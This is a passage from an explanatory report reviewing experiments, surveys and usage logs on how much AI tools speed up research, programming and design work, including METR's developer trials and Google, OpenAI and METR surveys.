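| Excitement | 5.7, then 3.9 | 4.4, then 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0, then 4.1 | 4.8, then 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4, then 3.4 | 4.6, then 4.0 |

The AI ideas' scores fell far more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, and chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The AI ideas also finished with lower scores on all four, but with only 43 projects, that final gap could be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but it doesn't establish that they were worse than the human ideas.

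A little of the drop came from changes made while the ideas were being carried out. Six of the AI ideas called for people to judge the results by hand, which was too slow and expensive, so the researchers substituted automatic scoring. Leaving those six out does not change the conclusion. The main reason for the drop seems to be that the first reviewers had to imagine the results. One of them said an AI idea would be exciting if the experiments showed "significant improvements". Reviewers of the finished work could see whether a method worked, and one noted that an AI idea did little better than a basic prompt. They also noticed weak comparisons and high computing requirements that hardly any of the first reviewers had mentioned.

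The people who carried out AI ideas spent an average of 94 hours on them, compared with 113 for human ideas, and less effort might have lowered the scores. But reviewers rated their code just as highly and judged that they had followed the original ideas just as closely. A more important limit is that all the ideas belonged to one narrow kind of AI research.

This weakens the case for reading the P&G ratings as a forecast. In the Stanford experiments, an idea's score before it was carried out was mostly a weak guide to its score afterwards, and the AI ideas rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. The P&G proposals may hold up better, because employees who knew the business chose and edited them, whereas nobody improved the AI's research ideas before the reviewers saw them. Without a follow-up at P&G, it is hard to tell how much of the 0.37 would remain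 once the proposals were carried out.

### AI comments on research drafts

AI can also help after the research is done, by criticising the draft. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, tested this on 31,020 preprints from 150 fields, posted on arXiv in the first half of 2024. They randomly selected half of the preprints and emailed their authors a link to an AI-written review, suggestions for the title and a grammar check. They did not contact the other authors.

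Over the next month, authors who got the email posted 0.044 revised versions per paper, compared with 0.039 for the others. This relative increase of 12.55% amounts to roughly 75 additional revisions across more than 15,000 papers. Some recipients presumably never opened the link, so the effect on those who read the comments was probably larger.

Wang and colleagues counted revisions but did not measure whether the revised papers were better. When they compared the old and new versions, they found about as many surface corrections in both groups and signs of more substantive changes among authors who got the comments, but they treat this as exploratory. Because revising takes time, research productivity may have risen if the comments led to better papers, but it may have fallen if authors were fixing minor points that no reader would have noticed.

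The email itself is a confound, since any message about a paper might remind its author to post a new version. The researchers considered sending the other authors an email without comments, but thought people would dismiss it as spam. As evidence that the comments mattered, they point out that authors who received them also used AI more in later papers. Among authors who had hardly used AI before, an estimated 15.0% of the text in their abstracts over the following year was AI-written, against 14.2% for the comparison group. This is not strong evidence, because an email showing what AI can do might encourage people to try it even if the comments were mediocre.

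Revisions increased by about 20% among authors based entirely outside English-speaking countries, and by similar amounts among authors early in their careers and those with less-cited work. The researchers detected no effect among authors with more advantages in location, experience and citations. They suggest that AI comments help most where other criticism is hard to get. Scientists in a company usually have colleagues who can read a draft, so they may have less to gain.

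### Experiments with designers and engineers

Figma, which makes design software, has tested one of its own AI tools. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) recruited 50 product designers and 50 product managers, who plan what a product should do and usually design less. Each participant had to make three changes to a social media app: give it a dark colour scheme, add an item to a menu, and build a panel of comments that opens with a click. Half of each group could use Figma Make, which edits a design in response to written instructions.

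Among participants who finished, those with the AI tool took about 20% less time on average. Most of the benefit went to managers, who saved almost 23 minutes, or 35%, over the three tasks. Designers saved time only on the hardest task, the comments panel, which they finished about 8 minutes, or 26%, faster. They were, if anything, slightly slower with AI on the colour scheme. One statistical model gives designers a total saving of 17%, which is only just statistically significant, but another gives a saving of about three minutes, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that they have not shown an overall saving for designers.

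The comparison of times leaves out everyone who failed to finish. Only 56% of the managers completed the comments panel, and the AI tool raised their chance of doing so by 38 percentage points. Some of the managers who finished with AI would have failed without it, and they were probably among the slower ones. The estimate that AI saved managers 15 minutes on this task is therefore probably too low, and for many of them, being able to complete the task at all was a more important gain than the time saved.

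All the participants worked from a picture of the finished design. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out much of a designer's job, such as dealing with vague requests and changing requirements. A designer who spends most of the week working out what to draw would save much less than 20% of it by drawing faster. The authors all work for Figma, which sells the tool, although an outside firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions.

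Experiments with people who design physical things have been much smaller. *Generative AI Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (2026) randomly assigned 36 students from various subjects to work on a building concept with or without AI. *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025) recruited 20 designers with a background in mechanical engineering, some of them still students, to work with AI-driven design software. With 18 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only an effect of nearly one standard deviation, about two and a half times the gain for individuals at P&G. Such a study can miss a useful gain, and any clear gain it does find is probably overestimated, because only a large difference could be distinguished from chance.

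## Randomised experiments on software and AI research work

Economists and computer scientists have tested AI on programmers far more often than on chemists or mechanical engineers. These tests are useful for studying industrial research because much of it is programming. The team at Microsoft and PNNL needed code to screen 32 million materials, engineers write their own simulations, and AI researchers do nearly all their experiments in software. Programmers are also easy to study because they already divide their work into small tasks and keep a dated record of every change. But a programming task usually begins after someone has decided what the program should do, and that decision is often the hard part of research.

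The programmers in METR's experiments work on open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and help improve. Each project keeps its code in a repository. A programmer proposes a change to the code by submitting a pull request, and the project's reviewers merge it into the repository if they approve it.

### Sixteen programmers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first experiment. The 16 programmers, whom METR paid $150 an hour, had worked on their repositories for an average of five years. The repositories were mature and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

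Each programmer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. They split up anything likely to take more than two hours. A simulated coin toss then marked each task "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed". When AI was allowed, the programmer could use any AI tool, or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and used it with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time spent on corrections that reviewers asked for.

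The programmers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. On a simple comparison of averages, the tasks with AI took 34% longer. By chance, though, the coin had given AI somewhat harder tasks, judging by the programmers' own forecasts. To allow for this, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the coin allowed it and 0 if not, and F is the programmer's forecast of the time without AI. The number β is the difference that AI makes between tasks with the same forecast. A β of about 0.17 means that AI multiplies the time by e^0.17, or 1.19, so the tasks took 19% longer. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer. AI therefore probably slowed these programmers down, but the slowdown could have been too small to matter.

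### The gap between felt and measured speed

Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they thought it had saved them 20%. The experts METR consulted were less accurate, with 34 in economics predicting a cut of 39% and 54 in machine learning predicting 38%.

If a task took four hours with AI, a programmer who thinks AI saved 20% of the time believes it would have taken five hours without it. METR's measurement implies that it would have taken about three hours and twenty minutes.

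The programmers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could usually tell a long task from a short one. But they misjudged what AI contributed, which is an easy mistake because nobody sees how long the same task would have taken without it.

AI may also have made the work feel easier without making it faster. Some of the programmers said working with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. Becker and colleagues labelled what people were doing in 74 usable screen recordings. When programmers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. The share they spent idle also rose somewhat. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they had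 often kept browsing social media long after the AI had finished, which used up the time it had saved, but that this happened much less during the experiment.

The programmers' mistake is a reason for caution about any self-report, including the answers to METR's 2026 survey of technical workers.

### Why AI might have slowed them down

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found some evidence for five. One was that the programmers were too optimistic about the AI. They were free to ignore it, so they would presumably have stopped using it if they had known it was slowing them down.

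Three of the other explanations for the slowdown concern the setting. The programmers knew their code extremely well, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. One said that in a specialised part of the code he maintained, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". The repositories were also big and complicated, and the AI sometimes made stray changes that somebody had to find and undo. Finally, the AI lacked the programmers' unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking line had to stay because old data depended on it.

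The fifth explanation is that the AI was unreliable. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. All of them said they had to modify its code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. In the recordings with AI allowed, they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output and about 4% waiting for it.

The programmers commented much more favourably on AI when the work was unfamiliar. One who had never used a particular feature of the version-control software thought AI had saved him three hours. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. This matters for research, where people often write short programs from scratch to answer a single question. However, the evidence for each explanation is weak, because dividing 246 tasks into subgroups leaves few in each.

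### Objections and METR's replies

Only 44% of the participants had used Cursor before. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison suspected the experiment mainly showed how long it takes to learn to work with AI, and that people get slower while they are learning. He pointed out that the one programmer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience had worked faster with AI. Nate Rush of METR replied that some earlier studies had found gains among programmers who had no more experience with their tools, so inexperience couldn't explain why METR's result was different. More than 90% of the participants also had reasonable experience prompting language models.

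METR's data give the learning theory little support, though they can't rule it out. People who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as people who hadn't, and nobody clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours. After the paper came out, a second programmer, who had been slower with AI, told METR that he had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. Counting him among the experienced users cuts their gain from about 25% to roughly zero, but two people are too few to settle the question.

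Programmers might also have abandoned the hardest tasks when they couldn't use AI, which would leave only easy tasks in the comparison group. They failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it, and those who finished all their tasks were still 21% slower with AI. Programmers also deliberately dropped 24 tasks, most often because they turned out to be too hard, but told METR that the random assignment had not influenced them.

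The programmers reported their own hours, but on the tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% by their reports and 25% by the length of the video. Nobody had reviewed about 12% of the tasks by the end of the study, so METR estimated how long programmers would spend on corrections to them. Extreme assumptions about this time, in either direction, gave slowdowns of 14% and 23%.

METR's answers to two other objections are weaker. The first is that programmers may have done more within each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work with AI, although that difference could be due to chance, and extra code isn't necessarily useful. The second is that programmers chose the order of their tasks after the coin toss, so they may have done the ones without AI when they were fresh.

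The 16 programmers were also not a random sample. About a quarter of them worked faster with AI, according to Willison, and a different 16 might have given a noticeably different average. Most of the tasks date from February and March 2025, so the result describes AI tools that are now out of date. The finding about perception is less dated because it concerns how well people judge a gain, not how good the models were that year.

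### The second experiment

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 57 programmers working on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first experiment. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer.

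| Programmers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Speed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer | 0.84 times |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 times |
| Late 2025, 47 new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 times |

The estimates went from a slowdown with AI to a small speedup, though both of the later intervals include zero effect. METR calls the data an unreliable signal and thinks the true gain was probably larger.

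The main problem was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join or return because a coin toss would bar them from using it on half their tasks. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Of those who took part, 30–50% withheld some tasks. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours by hand, because he would find it painful if the coin toss ruled out AI.

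METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some people probably refused because of the lower pay, so the refusals are not solely a measure of how much programmers value AI.

Agents made it harder to define how long a task takes. A programmer might give an agent a task, work on something else for 50 minutes while it runs, and then spend 10 minutes checking the result. The task took an hour but only 10 minutes of her attention. Some participants told METR they had trouble saying how long such tasks had taken. If they reported close to the full hour, the experiment would understate their productivity gains.

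Some participants left tasks unfinished after being randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of his no-AI tasks. Others said their finished work differed with and without AI, for example in code quality or the amount of documentation and tests.

### How withheld tasks hide a gain

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. She is unwilling to do those four without AI, so she submits only the six to METR's experiment. METR randomly assigns each of the six to be done with or without AI, and correctly finds that AI saves 5% of the time on them.

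All ten tasks would take 100 hours without AI. With it, the six submitted tasks take 57 hours and the four withheld ones take 16, for a total of 73 hours. The true saving is therefore 27%, which means she works 1.37 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.05 times in the experiment. Recruiting a thousand programmers like her would narrow the confidence interval around the experiment's estimate of 5%, but it would not move that estimate closer to 27%.

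In general, if AI saves a fraction s of the time on the submitted tasks and h on the withheld ones, the true saving is (1 − w)·s + w·h, where w is the withheld tasks' share of the hours that all the tasks would take without AI. Longer tasks therefore count for more. If each of the four withheld tasks would have taken 20 hours without AI instead of 10, the true saving would be 36%.

The 27% can't be applied to METR's data. The 30% to 50% is the share of programmers who withheld some tasks, and the share of tasks they withheld is unknown. If 40% of programmers each withheld a quarter of their tasks, a tenth of all tasks would be missing, and with the same savings the true figure would be 10.5%. METR thinks the missing tasks are a minority, which would limit the error, but it doesn't know how much time AI saved on them because they never entered the experiment.

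The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used the tasks that programmers did submit to explore how missing tasks and programmers might affect the result. AI saved about 6% of the time across all submitted tasks. It saved 12% on tasks where the programmer had expected to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The programmer who gained most saved an estimated 25%. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and programmers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest savings in the data. Under those assumptions, the overall saving would be about 20%.

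TFD uses assumptions chosen to favour a large gain and does not present 20% as a best guess. But 20% isn't an upper limit either, because the withheld tasks may have gained more than any in the sample. The programmer who expected AI to turn 20 hours into two expected a 90% saving, though he may well have been too optimistic, as the programmers in the first experiment were.

METR is considering giving everyone the same fixed tasks, so that people can't withhold any, but those tasks would be less like real work. It could also assign AI to people rather than to tasks. Participants would then have no reason to hide particular tasks, but those who love AI would be even less willing to join, because they might have to do every task without it. Comparing different people also gives a less precise answer than comparing tasks done by the same person. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade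 more people to follow the rules.

### Experiments inside companies

Companies can avoid part of this problem by giving an AI tool to randomly chosen employees and measuring what everyone produces in their normal jobs. The largest such experiment covered 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third big American company. The tool was an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. Cui and colleagues, the economists who ran the study, found that it raised completed tasks by 26%, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). They also estimated that weekly pull requests rose by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture.

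If people worked the same hours, a 26% rise in completed tasks would mean each task took about 21% less time. That seems to conflict with METR's first result, but the participants were different. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), a case study of AI-assisted programming in a large company, describes the gain as concentrated among junior programmers, with little or none for senior programmers who knew their code. METR's 16 programmers were all senior and knew their code.

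The experiments also measure different outcomes. METR fixed the tasks before randomising them, but Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, and AI can change how people divide up their work. A programmer who used to submit one change of 200 lines might submit two of 100 because the AI works better on small pieces. Her count doubles although she has done no extra work. On the other hand, the company experiments include whatever people chose to do with AI, including the tasks that METR's participants would have held back.

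Older laboratory experiments produced larger gains on easier work. In one by Peng and colleagues, programmers with Copilot finished a basic web server 55.8% faster. Becker and colleagues object that the task is unlike most programming and that Copilot's training data probably included many similar programs. The participants could also see the automatic tests their code had to pass.

More recent evidence from companies is mixed. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of coding agents, cites some randomised experiments in ordinary workplaces that found no significant change in merged pull requests and one that found a clear rise. Even when pull requests rise, customers may not get more software. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), which compared 718 firms without random assignment, found that coding agents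 increased pull requests by 23% but did not significantly increase the amount of finished software.

### Fourteen studies pooled

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of programmers' productivity, ten of them randomised. On average, AI raised productivity by 0.33 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.09 to 0.58). The average gain was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. The last two are not clearly different from zero, but they come from only three and four studies respectively, so the meta-analysis could easily have missed a worthwhile gain in either setting.

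Part of the contrast between laboratory and workplace results may come from measuring effects in standard deviations. If AI saves two hours on tasks that average ten, the effect is 0.5 when the standard deviation of task times is four hours, but only 0.2 when it is ten hours. Laboratory experiments usually give everyone the same task, while ordinary work mixes quick fixes with week-long projects, so the same percentage saving will tend to look larger in the laboratory. The simpler tasks used in laboratories probably also matter, as Maier and colleagues suggest.

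The average of 0.33 is a poor forecast for any particular company because the studies' results vary so much. Given the paper's estimate of that variation, true effects in different settings could plausibly range from about −0.6 to 1.3. Studies with a lower risk of bias found an average effect of 0.08, compared with 0.50 for the others, although this difference could be due to chance.

Maier and colleagues found that the average gain had not grown as they added newer studies, and suggest that better models may not be the main source of gains. Their data provide little evidence either way, because they stopped searching for studies in December 2025 and most of the studies used Copilot or other tools built on models from the GPT-3 era, even when the papers appeared in 2024 or 2025. METR's second experiment came out too late to be included.

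Studies also differ widely in what they measure. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 indicators of programmers' productivity in the research on AI assistants. A typical study used about five of them.

### Results from late 2026

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tests whether programmers get more done with a better model. In June 2026, a US government order forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on a standard coding test. The study followed 297 of these users and compared them with 8,908 programmers who had never used Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by only an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

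This was not a randomised experiment, and it compared two strong models rather than AI with no AI. The measure also left little room for improvement, since about 93% of the users' pull requests were already being merged within a week. In a sample that Hua examined, the person who wrote the pull request had also merged it in 95% of cases, so a merge seldom meant that anyone else had approved the work. Users had Fable 5 for only three days before they lost access, which was hardly long enough to take on more ambitious projects.

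The newest randomised result concerns research rather than software development. In March 2026 economists and sociologists recruited social scientists who did not yet use coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that after six months the 400 had started 14% more empirical projects than the comparison group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months may be too short for a new project to become a paper, or something other than starting projects may limit how many papers these researchers produce.

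Researchers with free access used AI only somewhat more than the others: 34% against 25% for cleaning data, 42% against 35% for analysis, and 39% against 28% for checking whether results hold up under different assumptions. The trial therefore measures the effect of offering people the tool, and the effect on those who took it up could be considerably larger than 14%. Anthropic makes Claude Code and, according to MIT's recruitment notice, donated the accounts.

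The same project shows why random assignment is worth the effort. Researchers who chose to adopt coding agents produced more research than those who didn't, and an automatic grader rated their work more highly. But these differences may only reflect which researchers chose to adopt agents, rather than any effect of the agents themselves.

Measurements of speed also reveal little about who is making the decisions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. When more than one choice was reasonable, they chose their agent's favoured option 86% of the time. The trial randomised which option the agent favoured, so the analysts' own opinions can't explain the figure. A company that uses such agents might get its analyses sooner but lose some of the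 independent judgement it pays its experts for.

Using AI may also weaken people's skills over time. In an earlier trial of 52 programmers, reported in Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), those who had AI help scored lower on a test of how well they understood the material, except when they used the AI to explain things rather than to do the work. An experiment that times people for a few hours would measure the immediate benefit but miss any loss of skill that made them slower or more careless a year later.

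## Researchers' own reports and the records of their AI use

Experiments are slow and expensive, and it is getting harder to recruit people who will work without AI. Asking researchers how much AI helps them, or studying records of their AI use, is much cheaper. Google, OpenAI and METR published surveys of this kind in 2026, with answers ranging from seven hours saved a week to a threefold gain in speed. These answers are self-reports, and METR's first programming experiment showed that people can feel faster with AI while it slows them down.

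### What the surveys asked

Codreanu and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind and a research group at MIT, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About three quarters said AI saved them time, and the average saving was 6.9 hours a week, according to the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技, in *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026).

OpenAI instead asked scientists how the time their work would take without AI compares, as a ratio, with the time it takes now. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who had free access to ChatGPT through an OpenAI programme, but its survey covered only 251 people. Respondents estimated that they would need 1.9 times as long without AI to do the same amount of work equally well, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026).

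That figure is an average over eight kinds of work. *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 智东西, gives the highest as 2.83, for writing research software, and the lowest as 1.35, for research administration. At those rates, a scientist who now spends 36 hours a week on software and four on administration would have needed 2.7 times as long without AI. With those hours reversed, she would have needed 1.5 times as long.

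METR ran its survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The largest group was 129 academics and PhD students, followed by 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. One question asked about speed and three asked about value:

- How many months would it have taken you, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of you, with the same skills but no AI, would your team have to hire to replace you?
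- What fraction of the value of your work would you have produced without AI?

Someone who answers "two months" to the first of these should answer "half" to the last, but METR found a meaningful gap between the two sets of answers. The medians for the three value questions ran from 1.4 to 2, and the median speed gain was 3. Respondents also answered one of the value questions for an earlier and a later date. The median was 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027.

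### Seven hours a week is not a doubling

Suppose a scientist's weekly work used to take 40 hours and AI saves her seven. She now needs 33, and if she fills the other seven with more work of the same kind, her output rises by a factor of 40/33, or 1.21. AI would have to save her 20 hours to double her output. The table converts each survey's answer in the same way, as if the answer applied to all of a person's work.

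| Survey answer | Output compared with no AI | Hours saved from a former 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Google, hours saved | 1.21 times | 7 |
| METR, lowest median for value | 1.4 times | 11 |
| OpenAI, same work without AI | 1.9 times | 19 |
| METR, highest median for value | 2 times | 20 |
| METR, median for speed | 3 times | 27 |

Some of these answers could be true of the same person, because nobody uses AI for everything. If AI makes a scientist 1.9 times as fast on work that used to take 15 hours, she finishes it in about eight hours and saves seven. She would also save seven hours if AI made her three times as fast on work that used to take ten and a half. In a 40-hour week, that threefold gain on about a quarter of her work is a 1.21-fold gain overall.

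This can't explain METR's value figures, which already refer to a person's whole output. But METR's respondents differed from Google's. They had been programming for 12 years on average, and half of them regularly used Claude Code. OpenAI's scientists reported their largest gain in programming.

Even 1.21 may be too high. If the 6.9 hours is an average over only the scientists who save time, the average for all the scientists is about 5.2 hours, and the gain is 1.15. Checking the AI's output also takes time. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that among scientists who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of the time saved on checking and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the scientists did not already subtract that time, taking off a quarter would also lower the gain to about 1.15. Both corrections together would lower it to 1.11.

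### Where the saved time goes

The scientists in Google's survey said they put most of the saved time back into research. According to DeepTech深科技, nearly 30% of that time went into producing more, about a fifth into running experiments and collecting data, and another fifth into harder problems. More than 80% said that their own or their laboratory's output had risen over the past three years. Hiring and new equipment could also have raised output, so the survey doesn't show that AI caused the increase.

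Much of the extra work is still waiting to be tested. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years, and 41% reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before. Physical experiments and data collection were named as the biggest constraint by 24% of the scientists, and by 30% of those in the physical sciences and engineering. DeepTech深科技 gives a hypothetical example of a group that used to propose ten good candidates a month and test eight. It now proposes a hundred but can test only ten, so its tested output has risen by a quarter.

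The value of the backlog depends on how good the hypotheses are. Codreanu acknowledged to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not look at their quality, though he suspects many are worth considering. The Stanford experiments are a reason for caution, because the AI's ideas lost their lead once researchers carried them out. Nearly half of Google's respondents also said that AI encouraged them to choose safer, more incremental projects. If they are right, a company might get more results from its laboratory without getting more surprising ones.

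OpenAI also asked the scientists in its survey to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI. Of the 250 who answered, 97.6% expected AI to bring it sooner, and almost three quarters expected to gain at least three years. These are forecasts by people who like the tool, and they don't show whether a company's research has sped up. When OpenAI asked the scientists what limited their work, about half named a shortage of time or staff, 44% named funding and a quarter named the difficulty of validating or reproducing results.

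### Who answered, and who was asking

Only about 2% of people replied to METR's emails. Suppose METR had written to 1,000 people, of whom 100 produce three times as much value with AI and 900 produce 1.2 times as much. The true average is 1.38. If six people from the first group and 14 from the second reply, the survey's average is 1.74, even if everyone answers accurately. METR paid about 70% of its participants, $200 on average, which probably attracted some people with no strong feelings about AI. It also recruited through its staff's professional networks, where far more people replied.

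The other two samples have similar problems. The scientists in Google's sample came from online panels, which may contain too many frequent users of AI, and 47% of them said they used it every day. Those in OpenAI's sample had applied for expanded access to ChatGPT and then chose to answer a survey about AI. 许 (2026) writes in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* that Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts the gains they report, because people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are worse at it.

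In June 2024 two large German research organisations, the Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society, invited all their employees to take part in a survey. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2025) analysed 6,215 complete responses from researchers, a sample broadly representative of the two organisations. The survey covered how researchers use AI, so it can't be used to estimate how much AI raises their output.

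Google and OpenAI sell the tools they studied. OpenAI released its results on the day it announced more free accounts for researchers (EconoTimes, *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time*, 2026), and the study's three authors all work for OpenAI, one as a contractor. But commercial interest can't fully explain the high numbers. METR sells no AI model and has published the best-known evidence that people overestimate AI, yet its respondents claimed gains at least as large as OpenAI's on the speed question and larger than Google's on every question.

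### METR's checks on its own answers

METR's own staff reported smaller value gains than any other group in the survey. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff know its earlier findings and so lower their estimates, making them more accurate. They might also be lowering them too far, or doing work that AI helps with less. Selection may also affect the result, because METR's staff were much more likely to reply than strangers were, so the survey would have missed fewer staff who were unimpressed by AI.

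METR also examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value. It could inspect public work that two of them had done with AI, and it is confident that both overstated the gain, or at least that any enormously more valuable work is not public. Two others described feats that didn't match what METR knows of agents' abilities. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive quantity of productive work, though METR thinks the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. METR had too little information to judge the remaining two. This small, informal check did not confirm any of the claimed tenfold gains in value.

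As another check, respondents were asked how much salary they would give up to keep their AI tools. The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary for a month's access, and some offered more than their whole estimated salary. These answers are consistent with a belief in large gains, but METR considers them weak evidence, partly because an employee's extra output mostly benefits the employer.

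None of these checks deals with mistakes that people haven't noticed. Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed accounts of using AI for a programming task from 527 researchers, most of them at American universities. More than half described running the code to see whether it worked, while few used automated tests or asked another person to review it. Researchers' confidence in their checking was unrelated to how they checked. A program can run without crashing and still give a wrong answer, so researchers may report in a survey that AI saved them time before they discover the error.

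### What the logs show

A log records what people did with a tool, whether or not they remember it. Google started with about 15 million Gemini interactions. Its software removed private and educational use, kept the occupations in which research is most common, and then searched the rest for scientific work. That left about 360,000 interactions, or 2.4% of the total, that probably concerned real research tasks. OpenAI's logs contain 580,186 scientific messages, sent between 20 August and 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions.

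Google and OpenAI report different main uses of AI in science. Data analysis and modelling made up about 42% of research interactions with Gemini. In OpenAI's data, reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's messages, and writing made up 27%. The two companies sorted messages into different categories, and Google's data include requests that other software sends to Gemini, so the difference may have little to do with the scientists themselves.

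Logs are better at showing how people divide the work with AI. Scientists asked ChatGPT to do a piece of research from start to finish by itself in only 0.4% of the requests in OpenAI's data. After about a third of requests, the scientist next asked for clarification, checking or a revision. In the survey, 45% complained about the time it takes to check and correct the output, the most common complaint. The log probably misses much of this checking, because a chemist who corrects a paragraph in a word processor or repeats a measurement in the lab sends no message.

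To protect privacy, OpenAI had software classify the messages and showed its researchers only the categories, so nobody could check the classification by hand. An AI company's log also omits people's use of other companies' tools. Above all, it doesn't record how long the work would have taken without AI, so anyone using a log to calculate a speed gain has to estimate that time.

### Estimating time from transcripts

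METR tried this with 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced with Claude Code in January 2026. It measured the time each person spent by counting the ten-minute windows in which they had typed at least one message. One language model summarised each transcript, and another estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same successful results. METR told the second model to exclude failed or abandoned work and time spent setting up the agents.

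Someone who typed messages in 12 ten-minute windows is counted as having worked for two hours. If the model estimates that an engineer would have needed ten hours to produce the same results, her speed gain is fivefold. Gains for the seven staff ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The person with the highest gain ran an average of at least 2.3 agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. METR's programming experiments had people do one task at a time, so they may have missed gains from running several agents at once.

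METR compared the model's estimates with 34 human ones and found that they typically agreed to within a factor of two or three. That is close enough to tell a gain of 1 from a gain of 10, but not a gain of 3 from a gain of 5. The model's time estimates were usually longer than the humans'. When several of the staff estimated their own speed gain at the end of the day, every estimate was lower than METR's calculation from their transcripts. So a figure calculated from records isn't necessarily more cautious than a self-report.

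METR calls the results a soft upper bound on its staff's productivity gain, for several reasons. People used Claude Code for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of one person's work, such tasks made up about 47% of the time the work would have taken without AI. If those tasks were worth nothing, a fourfold gain in speed would be only a 2.1-fold gain in value. Staff also tend to specialise, so they would have done the work faster without AI than the engineer assumed in the model's estimates. And the transcripts leave out the rest of the day. A researcher who spends four hours coding at four times her old speed and four hours in meetings does what used to be 20 hours of work in eight, a 2.5-fold gain.

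The method of counting time probably inflates the figures further. If someone reads the agent's code for half an hour without typing, that time isn't counted. The bound is "soft" because a person could in principle gain even more from AI outside Claude Code, though METR doubts that any of these seven did.

### Inside industrial laboratories

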